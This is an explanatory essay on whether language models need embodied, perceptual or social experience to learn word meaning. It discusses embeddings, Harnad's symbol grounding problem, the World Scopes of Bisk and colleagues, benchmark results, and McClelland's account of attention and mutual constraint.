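# Do language models need embodied or interactive experience to learn what words mean?

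## How a model learns words from text, and what grounding would add

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict missing or next pieces of text. After training on enough writing, it can translate, answer questions and define almost any word. Researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and philosophy disagree about whether this training has taught it what the words mean. A child learns "cup" while looking at cups, drinking from them, dropping them and hearing other people ask for them. A text-only model, which is trained on nothing but text, gets only the word "cup" and the words around it.

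In 2020 two groups argued that this leaves something out. Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues argued in *Experience Grounds Language* that shared experience of the world makes utterances meaningful, and they sorted the experience a learner might draw on into five widening ranges, called World Scopes. James McClelland and colleagues saw a different gap, because they treated language as one part of a wider system for understanding situations. Both proposals are easier to judge once we know how a network learns about meaning from text, since it clearly learns quite a lot.

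### From prediction to embeddings

In the narrow technical sense, according to Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, a language model is a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. After "So long and thanks for", their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Training works like a guessing game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used to study how predictable English is. The network sees a passage up to some point, guesses the next word and then receives the right answer. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern its computations, so that the right answer would have been slightly more probable. Then the next word comes up, and so on through billions or trillions of words. (Real systems work with "tokens",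 which are words or parts of words. The difference doesn't matter here.)

Nobody tells the network any facts during this process, but learning facts helps it predict words. The missing word in "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by ..." is easier to predict if the network has learned that all three are flowers. "The room wasn't just big it was ..." is easier to complete if it has learned that "enormous" is further up the scale of size than "big".

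Inside the network each word takes the form of an embedding, a list of numbers. The simplest way to make one needs no neural network at all. Take a large body of text, find every occurrence of a word, look at the four words on either side, and count. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, give these counts from Wikipedia:

| | times near "pie" | times near "data" | times near "computer" |
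|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| strawberry | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| digital | 5 | 1683 | 1670 |
| information | 5 | 3982 | 3325 |

Each row is a small embedding. A full one of this kind would have a column for every word in the vocabulary, often between 10,000 and 50,000 of them, nearly all zeros. The usual way to compare two rows is to treat them as arrows in space and take the cosine of the angle between them: multiply the rows column by column, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two arrows, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For "cherry" and "information" that comes to

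(442 × 5 + 8 × 3982 + 2 × 3325) / (442.1 × 5187.7) ≈ 0.018.

The same calculation gives 0.996 for "digital" and "information". Because counts are never negative, the scale runs from 0 to 1, so "information" is close to "digital" and far from "cherry". Dividing by the lengths matters because common words have large counts with everything and would otherwise look similar to everything.

"Cherry" and "strawberry" have a similarity of more than 0.999 on these columns, which is too high because none of the three columns bears on what separates the two fruits. A longer row would distinguish them better. The size of the window also matters. In one experiment that Jurafsky and Martin describe, embeddings built from two words on either side captured what sort of thing Hogwarts is, placing "Hogwarts" nearest to other fictional schools. Embeddings built from five words on either side captured what goes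 on there, placing it nearest to "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy".

Newer methods replace counting with prediction. The word2vec program of 2013 starts every word off with random numbers and trains a classifier to judge whether word *c* is a genuine neighbour of word *w*. It multiplies their embeddings together as above, without dividing by length, and squashes the result into a probability:

P(neighbour) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*c*·*w*)).

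Each time "apricot" appears near "jam", word2vec adjusts their embeddings to raise the estimated probability that the two words occur together. It also picks a few random words, such as "Tolstoy", and moves the embedding of "apricot" away from theirs. The result is a list of 50 to 1,000 numbers for each word, which works better than the long rows of counts in practically every application. Word2vec gives "mouse" a single embedding for both the animal and the device. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, large language models have largely overcome this problem. They recompute a word's embedding in each sentence, so "mouse" has different embeddings in a sentence about a mouse that ran and one about a mouse that broke.

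### The distributional hypothesis

All of these methods rest on the distributional hypothesis, the claim that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. It is usually credited to two linguists of the 1950s, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth. Harris observed that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same surroundings, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some. He proposed that the more two words differ in their surroundings, the more they differ in meaning, at least roughly. Firth's sentence "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" became the slogan for the idea.

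Harris and Firth had different ideas of context. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, went back to the original writings and found that Harris wanted a linguistics that started from recorded language and needed no help from history, psychology or even meaning. Firth started from what he called the "context of situation", which included the people and objects present as well as the words. Papers on text-only methods often quote Firth's line about knowing a word by the company it keeps, but he would have wanted the situation included along with the text.

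Even on Harris's narrower reading, the hypothesis lets a learner infer a lot about a word's meaning from its contexts. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an unfamiliar word, "ongchoi", in sentences where it is delicious sautéed with garlic, superb over rice, and has leaves that go with salty sauces. Most readers will correctly conclude, without being shown any, that it is a leafy green something like spinach (its English name is water spinach). But those readers already knew what garlic, rice and leaves were. The embeddings in the table above were computed without any such knowledge. Replacing every word in Wikipedia with its own code number would leave the counts, and therefore the cosines, unchanged.

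### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) illustrates learning words without grounding by imagining someone who has to learn Chinese using only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. The learner looks up a word and finds a string of other Chinese words, and looking those up leads to more strings. Harnad compares this to a merry-go-round, because the learner never reaches anything except further symbols.

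Harnad thinks that learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone would be very hard, but perhaps not hopeless, for someone who already has a first language. People who decipher ancient scripts do something similar, and they can do it because they already know a language and know about the world. If Chinese were to be the learner's first language, Harnad thinks the task would be impossible. A reader who already knows Chinese can find meaning in the dictionary, but that meaning comes from the reader. The symbol grounding problem is how a system could have meanings of its own that rest on something besides more symbols.

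Under Harnad's proposed solution, a learner needs direct experience for only some words. The learner needs something like a copy of the patterns that horses cast on the retina to tell one horse from another, and a detector, mostly learned, for the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys to call an animal a "horse". The names attached to such detectors are elementary words, which the learner can use to learn further words by description, in the form "An X is a Y that is Z" (a foal is a horse that is young). A later paper, *Symbol grounding and the origin of language*, reports an analysis of real dictionaries that found a core of more concrete words, which people learn earlier and by direct experience. If that is right, the argument is about how a learner gets its first words, and much of its later vocabulary might come from text.

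The target in 1990 was a kind of program that has since gone out of fashion, one that shuffled arbitrary symbols according to explicit rules. Harnad saw neural networks as part of the solution, since they could learn the detectors. Today's language models are neural networks, and an embedding is not an arbitrary mark, because its position reflects how people use the word. It is tempting to think that the problem has gone away. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that it comes back in a new form: a text-only network relates lists of numbers to other lists of numbers, and something still has to connect them to cherries. (A well-known thought experiment about an octopus that eavesdrops on two people's messages presses the same worry.)

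One reply is that the counts in the table reflect how people talk about things. "Cherry" often appears near "pie" because people put cherries in pies. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that if language models get any grounding from text, they get it because people's habit of talking about things leaves traces in the relations among words, which training turns into stable numerical relations. A dictionary holds few such traces and the web holds an enormous number, so Harnad's learner and a text-only model are not in quite the same position. The two sides disagree about whether more and better traces could ever amount to a connection with the things themselves.

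### Grounding, embodiment and interaction

In the debate about word meaning, grounding is a connection between a word and the things, perceptions or actions it is about, beyond its connections to other words. Coelho Mollo and Millière count five meanings of the term in the literature and rightly complain that people confuse them. Linguists also use it for the way speakers check that they have understood each other, as when someone asked for "the box" replies "Which one?"

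Embodiment means that the learner perceives and acts through a real or simulated body. It is one route to grounding, and training on captioned photographs is another. Suppose a developer trains a network to match millions of images with their captions. The network learns to represent pictures and sentences as points in the same space, where a photograph of a zebra lands close to sentences about zebras. This links the word "zebra" to how zebras look, even though the network has no body.

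Interaction is learning in which the learner's own actions or words change what it experiences next. A network that learns from hours of video filmed by a camera on a toddler's head has no body and no influence over where the camera points, so it gets grounding without interaction. A program that learns by writing code, running it and reading the error messages also has no body, but it interacts constantly, and most of the feedback it gets is text. That feedback arguably grounds "crash" and "compile", since those words are about what happens inside computers, but it does nothing obvious for "lukewarm".

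Keeping the terms apart matters because people who want "more than text" often want different things. Someone persuaded by the zebra case will ask for pictures, but no number of pictures will satisfy someone who thinks a learner must test its guesses. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to refer to things in the world.

### What could count as knowing a meaning

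"Meaning" is no easier to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* (2015) surveys many theories, and three ideas from it often come up in arguments about language models.

One is reference, the relation between a word and what it picks out in the world. On Hilary Putnam's view, "water" refers to the stuff in our rivers and lakes, whatever a speaker believes about its chemistry. Reference can also depend on the occasion. In an example from the entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, "The cat is sleeping," said at home one November afternoon, is about a particular cat named Lola. A listener could not learn that from any amount of statistics about the word "cat".

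Philosophers also speak of conceptual role, the part a word or concept plays in a thinker's inferences and its relations to other concepts. "The queen of Thebes" and "Oedipus's mother" referred to the same woman, but Oedipus, who married her without knowing she was his mother, drew very different conclusions from the two descriptions. Reference alone cannot explain this difference. Ludwig Wittgenstein in his later work, and the "ordinary language" philosophers after him, identified the meaning of a word with what people do with it. On this view, knowing what "sorry" means is largely knowing when to say it and what it commits you to.

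People can have one of these kinds of ability without the other. The philosopher Diego Marconi separates inferential competence (drawing conclusions, giving synonyms) from referential competence (naming the thing in front of you, fetching the spoon on request). A layman who has lived among manatees may be better at recognising one than a bookish zoologist who knows more about them. Some patients have lost one kind of competence and kept the other. A text-only model is an extreme case of the bookish zoologist. If meaning is conceptual role, embeddings look like a decent start, because they record relations among words. It is much less clear what they contribute if meaning is reference. If meaning is use, a chatbot at least takes part in that use, because people talk with it, but one can doubt that it has the purposes for which people use words.

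### Three senses of "needed"

The claim that language models need grounding can mean at least three things. Grounding may be needed in principle, because nothing a system learns without it could count as meaning. It may be needed in practice, because a system without it would learn meanings poorly or need far more data to learn them. Or it may be needed for human-like meaning, because an ungrounded system's word meanings would differ from people's, even if they were useful.

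A person can accept one of these claims and reject another, as Lake and Murphy do in *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines* (2021). They argue that word meanings must be grounded in perception and action if a model is to explain how people understand words. But they think many applications don't need this grounding, because an engineering approach that ignores human psychology will be sufficient, and they count translation and summarization among its successes. They suspect that more human-like representations would still help with harder language tasks.

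A text-only model that performs well is evidence against the claim that grounding is needed in practice, but it barely affects the claim that grounding is needed in principle. In *Language Writ Large*, for example, Harnad (2024) admits that ChatGPT's abilities surprised him and looks for an explanation in regularities of language that appear only at very large scale. But he still holds that ChatGPT lacks the direct sensorimotor grounding that would connect its words to their referents. A reader who finds this stubborn is probably asking whether grounding is needed in practice, while the dictionary argument concerns whether it is needed in principle.

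### What "language model" covers now

When Bisk and colleagues wrote in 2020, most of their field was training networks only on text from the internet. Most leading models now also take images, and many learn partly by trial and error as agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "LLM" sometimes for language-only systems and sometimes for any large model of the same general design that handles language, code, images or commands to other software, with the intended sense marked where it matters. It defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effects and uses the feedback to adapt.

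Training has changed along with the inputs. Jurafsky and Martin describe four stages. The model still learns to predict the next word first, then trains on examples of instructions with good responses. Next, people or other models pick the better of two responses, and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. Finally, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and receives a reward when it gets them right. This last stage is interaction, because the feedback depends on what the model itself produced. The interaction is rather limited, though, since the feedback on a mathematics problem may be only a score.

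An agent can also act without learning anything lasting from its actions. When it searches the web during a task, it responds to what it finds, but its weights stay fixed, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that whatever it picked up is gone when the conversation ends. Its word meanings change in a lasting way only if a developer trains it on such episodes.

"Language model" is therefore too broad a term for the question. It is more useful to ask what each kind of training adds: text alone, text with pictures, action with consequences, or conversation with people who react. A failure by a text-only model from 2020 is weak evidence about a current model that learned from images and from its own mistakes. Likewise, a current model's perfect description of a kitchen is weak evidence about what text alone can teach, because the model may have been trained on many pictures of kitchens.

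## Bisk and colleagues: five widening ranges of experience

*Experience Grounds Language* came out in November 2020 at one of the main conferences in natural language processing, the field that builds programs to handle human language. Bisk and eleven colleagues wrote it as a call to their own field. They granted that models trained on text alone were remarkably effective, but thought that many of the remaining mistakes arose because the models could not relate language to the physical world it describes or to the social interactions it makes possible. They used the World Scopes to ask how far a learner's experience limits the meanings it can learn.

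### The five World Scopes

The World Scopes are nested, so each one includes the experience in the one before it and adds something.

World Scope 1 is a corpus, a collection of text that researchers have selected and often labelled by hand. The standard example is the Penn Treebank, a body of English sentences with their grammar marked. When programs sorted the words of a corpus into a few classes, the classes resembled parts of speech. With more classes, they began to resemble groups of words with related meanings. But such a corpus covers only a small part of the language, and a smaller part of what people use language to talk about.

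World Scope 2 is the internet or, at its largest, everything anyone has ever written. Word2vec trained on 1.6 billion tokens in 2013, and a successor used 840 billion a year later. By 2020 models could also take in several sentences at once. Bisk and colleagues thought that such models learned a good deal about how words relate and what follows from a sentence. To show what they thought was missing, they asked whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana.

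A learner in World Scope 1 probably has no answer, beyond knowing that these are all common nouns for things one can hold. A learner that reads the whole internet may also learn that oranges and baseballs both roll. Bisk and colleagues thought it was unlikely to learn how much each object gives when squeezed, how its surface feels, or how big it is compared with the others.

World Scope 3 adds perception. Speech carries stress and sarcasm that writing leaves out, and touch helps a learner understand "heavy" and "soft". Bisk and colleagues borrow an example from Eugene Charniak, an AI researcher who tried in the 1970s to write down what a person knows about painting. They think collecting more text-only painting manuals is the wrong approach unless some of the words already connect to things. In the orange example, a learner that has watched plenty of video can see that oranges squash more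 easily than baseballs, but it will probably misjudge the force involved because people on film treat baseballs much more roughly.

In World Scope 4 the learner has a body and can squeeze the orange for itself, so it can see why it is a good question whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. An orange and a baseball have a similar texture and weight, so you can handle them in similar ways, while an orange and a banana both have peels, deform under pressure and are food. Two more of the paper's questions draw on similar practical knowledge: whether a car will fit through a tunnel, and whether a ceramic plate or a paper plate makes the better frisbee. Most people have never read about either, but they have steered things through gaps and thrown things. Bisk and colleagues suspect that people need some knowledge of this kind to understand words, even though it can't be put into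 words.

World Scope 5 covers social experience, through which the learner finds out how its words affect other people. A dictionary can define "hate" as strong dislike, but a toddler learns the word's effect by saying "I hate you" to a parent. J. L. Austin, a philosopher who studied how people act by speaking, gives another example, the word "BULL" on a fence. The word names an animal, but someone about to climb the fence should take it as a warning. Photographs of bulls would not teach them to do that, because the warning depends on who put the word there and why.

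### Three tests

The paper sums up the steps from the internet upwards in a slogan with three endings: you can't learn language from the radio, from a television, or by yourself. (The middle one leans partly on studies of how badly young children learn from screens.) Each ending comes with a test, and all three tests are negative:

- A learner is not in World Scope 3 if it can perform its task without sensory perception, such as sight, hearing or touch.
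- A learner is not in World Scope 4 if someone can enumerate the space of actions and consequences in its environment.
- A learner is not in World Scope 5 if cleverly pre-programmed agents could take the place of its cooperators and achieve the same goals.

Giving a model images isn't enough to pass the perception test, because the model may be able to do without them. If a visual quiz includes the question "What colour is the banana?", a model that always answers "yellow" will do well without using the image, and by this test it is still in World Scope 2.

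The test for embodiment is odder. It rules out a chess program, as one would hope. Taken literally, it also rules out some of the settings that Bisk and colleagues themselves list for embodied agents, such as two-dimensional mazes and grid worlds, where a programmer could write out every move and its result. Yet it seems to admit a program that writes and runs code, since nobody can list everything that arbitrary code might do. So the test depends more on how open-ended an environment is than on whether the learner has a body. Similarly, under the social test, talking to people doesn't qualify a learner if a script could have taken their place.

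Another problem with the perception test is that its results depend on how good text-only models are. If a text-only model learns to answer the orange question well, the question no longer requires perception, so answering it no longer puts a learner in World Scope 3. No success by a text-only model could therefore refute the World Scopes as a way of classifying learners. Such a success could still refute the paper's predictions about which questions a given learner would be unable to answer, and those predictions are the more interesting part of the paper.

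By these tests, Bisk and colleagues said, most research in their field was still in World Scope 2, which they thought was at odds with the field's origins and goals. They wrote that their definitions did not invalidate the existing work, much of which had a different goal from language learning. They wanted to enrich it from a "parallel tradition" of research on the contextual and social nature of language. Researchers could begin by adding images or video to a familiar task such as translation.

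### Was text running out?

One reason to make the call in 2020 was that the gains from text seemed to be shrinking. The evidence came from LAMBADA, a test in which a program reads a passage and must predict its last word. *The LAMBADA dataset* (2016) describes a filter that kept only passages on which several simple language models failed, so that success would depend on using the broader context. The first programs tested did worse than picking a random capitalised word from the passage, which requires no understanding and is right about 7% of the time.

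By early 2020 models were scoring far higher, but progress seemed to have stalled. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (another name for weights), Megatron-LM had 8.3 billion and Turing-NLG had 17 billion. The largest was about eleven times the size of the smallest, but all three scored under 68% and within a few points of each other. An early version of *Experience Grounds Language* concluded that expanding hardware and data by further orders of magnitude "is not the path forward".

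OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), quotes that sentence and disputes it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and scored 76.2% on the test, about 8 points above the previous best. In the final version of their paper, Bisk and colleagues acknowledged the gain but pointed out that about a quarter of the test remained unsolved. They also weakened their original claim, now saying that further expansion would bring rapidly diminishing gains.

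Bisk and colleagues left out another figure from the GPT-3 paper. The model's score on LAMBADA rose to 86.4% when it was first given some worked examples in a fill-in-the-blank format, such as "Alice went to visit her friend ____". The missing word in LAMBADA always ends the passage, but an ordinary language model isn't given that information, so it also assigns probability to words that could continue the sentence. Some of its "errors" are therefore good English. The examples show that the answer should be a single final word. The model still got about 14% of the passages wrong with the examples, but the improvement suggests that some of the quarter it missed without them had nothing to do with understanding.

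The 86.4% may itself be too high. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), a paper on another model, reports that GPT-3 was trained on the book collection that all the LAMBADA passages came from, and that OpenAI estimated that 57% of the test examples were in GPT-3's training data. OpenAI's analysis suggested that this overlap made a negligible difference, but the other model's creators suspected that it explained part of GPT-3's lead over their model.

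Later results also show the flattening, at least on the plain version of the test. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) gives scores for six models of different sizes from one family. Going from 44 million to 417 million parameters, slightly less than a tenfold increase, raised accuracy from 30.1% to 51.9%. Going from 7.1 billion to 280 billion raised it from 68.5% to 74.5%, or under 4 points for each tenfold increase. *Olmo 3* (2025) compared a dozen models of 24 to 70 billion parameters, whose LAMBADA scores ranged from 58.3% to 79.6%. The Olmo 3 model, trained on trillions of tokens of web pages, academic papers and code, scored 75.7%, about the same as GPT-3 without examples.

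Changes in method moved the score more than one would expect if the ceiling were set by what text can teach. *GLM-130B* (2022) reports 80.2% without examples, which its creators attribute to letting the model attend to a passage in both directions instead of only left to right. In *GPT-Fathom*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested many models in the same set-up, with a single worked example. GPT-3 scored 53.6%, compared with 72.5% in OpenAI's own one-example test. A later OpenAI model trained on code scored 84.9%, and a version of GPT-4 scored 87.8%. Because the same model's score can change by nearly 20 points with the set-up, the benchmark is poor evidence for where the limits of text lie.

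Bisk and colleagues were roughly right about the LAMBADA curve but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Models that had stalled on LAMBADA kept improving at other things, including the physical common sense that text supposedly lacked. It is harder to say whether the field could have got this far on text alone, because developers have since added images and trial-and-error learning, which is more or less what Bisk and colleagues had asked for.

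### The example questions since 2020

Nobody seems to have published a test of the orange, tunnel and plates examples themselves, but the closest early evidence supports the sceptics. In 2023 the psychologist Arthur Glenberg and the doctoral student Cameron Jones described very similar questions in *It takes a body to understand the world*, an article in The Conversation. One was whether to fan the coals of a barbecue with a paper map or a stone. Another was whether to use a sandwich wrapper or a hamburger bun to cover your hair for work in a fast-food restaurant. GPT-3 chose the stone and the bun. It did better overall than a model from about twenty years earlier, but significantly worse than people, and Glenberg and Jones concluded that understanding language the way humans do requires a body.

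But GPT-3 was only one model, and it was already old in 2023. PIQA, a test of physical common sense that Bisk helped create in 2020, provides a longer record. Each item gives a practical goal and two ways of achieving it, one of which won't work. Given some worked examples, GPT-3 scored 82.8%, compared with 79.4% for the best earlier model, but people still scored more than 10 points higher. In the *Olmo 3* comparison, the best model reached 93.3%. These scores came from slightly different versions of the task, and OpenAI flagged a possible leak of PIQA items into GPT-3's training data, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain, but scores did not stall as they did on LAMBADA.

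*Global PIQA* (2025) extends the idea to more than 100 languages, with over 350 researchers writing and checking the questions. Some of the questions draw on the study that introduced the problem of the map and the stone. Some commercial models averaged over 90% on the two-option questions written separately in each language. For another part of the test, researchers wrote about a hundred four-option questions in English on the properties and uses of objects, avoided local customs, and had the questions translated. But on this part, the best commercial model scored 68 points lower in its worst language than in its best.

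That gap is hard to explain by a lack of eyes and hands, because the model lacked them in every language, and oranges squash the same way whatever the language. The model did poorly in languages with little text, so if anything, the weak scores show a shortage of World Scope 2. The high scores are weaker evidence of what text alone can teach, because leading commercial models have also trained on images.

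The frisbee question shows why this kind of prediction is risky. A reader can answer it without ever throwing a plate, because physicists have written about flat objects in flight. *Beer Mats make bad Frisbees* (Ostmeyer, Schürmann and Urbach, 2021) explains why a spinning beer mat flips over in the air and ends up with backspin. A real frisbee largely avoids this because it is much heavier and has specially shaped edges. A reader who knows that can reason that the ceramic plate will probably fly better than the paper one, even though text doesn't give them a feel for the throw. "BULL" is no safer as an example, since many stories and safety leaflets describe people reading signs as warnings. Failing to understand the word on a real fence would be a different kind of failure, which a written question can't test for.

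### The missing premise

*Experience Grounds Language* argues, roughly, that people understand each other because they share experience of a physical and social world, and that text leaves out much of that experience. It concludes that a model that learns only from text will miss what makes language meaningful.

The fact that text omits a great deal doesn't show that it cannot supply meaning, just as a recipe that omits how to hold a spoon doesn't show that nobody can learn to cook from books. The argument needs another premise. One possibility is that a learner can't work out from text what it omits, which would make experience necessary in practice. Another is that working it out wouldn't be enough, because meaning consists in what people do with words and a mere reader isn't doing it. That would make experience necessary in principle.

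Bisk and colleagues make points that support both. On the practical side, they cite studies in which embeddings failed to capture many perceptible features of things, and they note that training to predict words gives little weight to rare events. They also doubt that any model could work out from reading alone that people exist, that stories unfold over time, or that people describe things in terms of causes. GPT-3's later results count against that last doubt. Trained only on text, it picked the right ending for five-sentence stories 87.7% of the time after seeing examples. It is hard to see how it could do that without some way of tracking who did what, when and why. The point about rare events holds up better, though it is as much an argument for more data or better training as for a body.

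Bisk and colleagues state the premise about use in their introduction, where they write that meaning comes from people using words to communicate and not from the statistics of words. They defend it in their discussion of World Scope 5 by appealing to Wittgenstein, Austin and linguists who think that children build up a language from whichever constructions they find useful. This view is respectable, but they mostly cite it rather than argue for it, and it doesn't by itself show that text is insufficient. Text is also a record of people using words, including apologies, threats, contracts and quarrels, often with an account of what happened next. To show that text is insufficient, they need to add that a learner must take part in the use. The example of the toddler and "I hate you" is meant to show this. It makes it plausible that toddlers learn the word by trying it out, but it doesn't show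 that someone who had read ten thousand novels would fail to understand it.

The premise that meaning comes from communication also supports some World Scopes better than others. World Scope 5 matters directly, while perception and embodiment matter because they give speakers something in common to talk about. On this view, a robot could handle thousands of oranges by itself and still have no idea what "orange" means. The case for cameras and robot arms therefore has to rest largely on the practical premise, which is tested again as models improve.

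Jacob Andreas, a co-author of the 2020 paper, has since argued that text contains more about how people use language than critics allow. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), he proposed that a model predicting the next word can infer what the writer was probably like, including their beliefs and goals, and that these inferences then shape what the model writes. Although Andreas said that language models model intentional communication only in a narrow sense, and described those of the time as error-prone, his view of World Scope 2 is more hopeful than the 2020 paper's.

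People who defend the need for experience today tend to grant that text carries a lot of meaning, but dispute whose meaning it is. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it, because they rely on connections between words and things that human writers made through perception, action and social practice. On this account, a model adds nothing to the grounding it inherits and can only damage it, by making things up. If that's right, text does supply a kind of grounded meaning, and the case for experience needs the further premise that second-hand grounding doesn't count, which is Harnad's complaint about meanings that come from the reader.

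Casey Kennington, a computer scientist who works on grounded language, takes a similar line in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). He insists that "text is not language" and holds that a model trained only on text has no notion of what concrete words mean. His students find it surprisingly hard to say what "red" means. They call it a colour or give a wavelength, yet any sighted child can pick out red things without knowing either. Kennington counts models that learn from images as a step in the right direction, but images are only a small part of how people experience an apple. He also accepts that useful information, "even a degree of linguistic meaning", can come from text, and that models learn what chairs and brooms are for if someone has written it down. He leaves open whether a chair means anything to a model that will never need to sit.

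Other recent defenders of the 2020 proposal stress the parts that developers have acted on least. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) examines words like "this" and "that", whose use depends on where the speaker is in relation to a thing. Citing earlier studies, it attributes models' difficulties with such embodied meaning to their lack of a body and of a place in a real situation, but notes that researchers still dispute how much grounded knowledge models have. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) recommends training embodied systems through continuous interaction with people, much as World Scope 5 proposes, in the hope that they will come to share human models of the world and human values. It also suggests that language models came first because text is compact, plentiful and easy to process, whereas the experience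 of a body moving through the world arrives continuously and takes a great deal of computation.

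## McClelland and colleagues: language as one part of a system for understanding situations

In *Placing language in an integrated understanding system*, McClelland, Hill and colleagues (2020) asked what happens in a person who understands a sentence, and what a machine would need to do the same. Bisk and colleagues, writing in the same year, asked what experience a learner needs. James McClelland is a psychologist who helped develop neural network models of the mind in the 1980s, and Felix Hill was a researcher at the AI company DeepMind. An earlier manuscript of the paper circulated as *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding*.

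McClelland and his colleagues thought that language models already worked on some of the same principles as the brain. But they objected that most of the models dealt only with language, and that none could remember anything outside a limited stretch of text. These problems are separate, since giving a model visual input doesn't improve its memory.

### Situations

A situation, in their sense, is a set of entities together with their properties, their relations and the ways these change. A cat on a mat and a boy hitting a ball are both situations. Situations can also be legal or imaginary, such as a court striking down a law or the plot of a novel. Understanding a situation means building a representation of it, which may be incomplete or wrong and will depend on the person's culture and purposes.

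If you read that John spread jam on some bread, and then that someone had dipped the knife in poison, you will probably conclude that John used that knife and that the bread is now dangerous, although you read neither. A silent film of the same events would lead you to the same conclusions. According to McClelland and colleagues, you draw them because you are thinking about a knife, some jam and some bread, and words are only one way to prompt those thoughts.

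McClelland and colleagues take their main evidence from experiments by the psychologist John Bransford and his collaborators. Some people heard that two frogs rested beside a floating log and a fish swam under "it". When they were later given the same sentence with "them" instead of "it", they said it wasn't the one they had heard. Other people heard that the frogs rested *on* the log. A fish that swims under that log also swims under the frogs, so changing the pronoun doesn't change the scene, and these people accepted the changed sentence. Since only the pronoun changed in both cases, people had apparently remembered the scene.

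People also combine what they hear with what they see, and do so before a sentence ends. Someone shown a full wine glass and an empty beer glass will look at the wine on hearing "The man will drink" and at the empty glass on hearing "The man drank".

All this is evidence about human readers, and it doesn't show that a machine needs anything besides text. The reader of the jam story works out from text alone that the bread is poisoned. That reader may be drawing on experience with knives in kitchens, so the question is whether a machine could learn enough about knives from reading. McClelland (2018), in *A computational cognitive neuroscience perspective on word meaning in context*, a draft that contributed to the joint paper, comes closest to an answer. "Couch" and "sofa" occur in similar sentences because couches and sofas are similar things and people do similar things with them. McClelland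 grants that a network can pick up some of this similarity from the sentences, but thinks a better model would get much of it from the objects.

McClelland and colleagues take a more modest position than Harnad. They write that text-trained networks do acquire knowledge of word meaning, and they don't argue that meanings learned from text fail to count. Their aim is "human-level" understanding, and they claim that, in practice, human-like meaning requires other experience too.

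### Clues that constrain one another

In "A boy hit a man with a bat", most readers take the bat to be what the boy used. In "A boy hit a man with a beard", the beard belongs to the man. Changing the noun also changes the grammar, because "with a bat" goes with "hit" and "with a beard" goes with "man". A reader can't work out the grammar before the meaning, since each depends on the other. McClelland and colleagues call the process of working out both together mutual constraint satisfaction.

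Context affects even how people read letters. McClelland's collaborator David Rumelhart once wrote a word that people read as "went" in a sentence about Jock and Jill going up a hill. When the same handwriting is pasted into a sentence about the pole vault, they read it as "event". Later words can also change how people hear earlier ones. In an experiment that McClelland describes, people heard "heel" when a burst of noise was followed by "eel of the shoe", but "wheel" when the last word was "wagon".

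The neural networks of the 1980s were partly an attempt to build this kind of process. McClelland and colleagues saw it again in the language models of 2018 to 2020, in a mechanism they call query-based attention (usually called "attention").

### Query-based attention, with numbers

Take the sentence "John hit the ball with the bat". The network has to adjust its embedding of "bat" towards the baseball kind and away from the animal. From "bat" it computes a query, a list of numbers that works like a search request for words that could help decide which bat this is. It compares the query with the embedding of every other word and gets a similarity score *s* for each. Then it turns the scores into weights:

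*w*ⱼ = exp(*g* · *s*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*g* · *s*ₖ)

Here *w*ⱼ is the weight of word *j*, the sum runs over all the words in the context, and *g* is a scale factor. The exponential makes every weight positive, and dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1. With invented similarities and *g* = 4:

| context word | similarity *s* | exp(4*s*) | weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.1 | 1.49 | 0.029 |
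| hit | 0.9 | 36.60 | 0.720 |
| the | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.020 |
| ball | 0.3 | 3.32 | 0.065 |
| with | 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.145 |
| the | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.020 |

The third column adds up to 50.80, so the weight of "hit" is 36.60 / 50.80, or about 0.72. A smaller *g* would spread the weight more evenly; with *g* = 1, "hit" would have a weight of only 0.29.

The network now multiplies each word's embedding by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose embeddings had two numbers, the first high for sport and the second high for animals, with "hit" at (0.9, 0.1), "ball" at (0.8, 0.1), "with" at (0.2, 0.2), "John" at (0.2, 0.3) and "the" at (0, 0). The sum is about (0.74, 0.12), which is mostly sport. The network uses this sum to shift the embedding of "bat" towards the meaning "thing you hit a ball with". In a real network, the numbers don't have such clear meanings. A real network also derives two lists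 of numbers from each word, a key to compare with the query and a value to add into the sum.

BERT, a 2018 model that learned by filling in blanks, does this for every word in a passage at once. It makes several queries per word and repeats the process over many layers. Once "hit" has changed the model's representation of "bat", the new representation can change that of "hit" in the next layer, which is close to what Rumelhart had in mind. The results are useful in translation, where English "ball" has to become *balle* or *ballon* in French.

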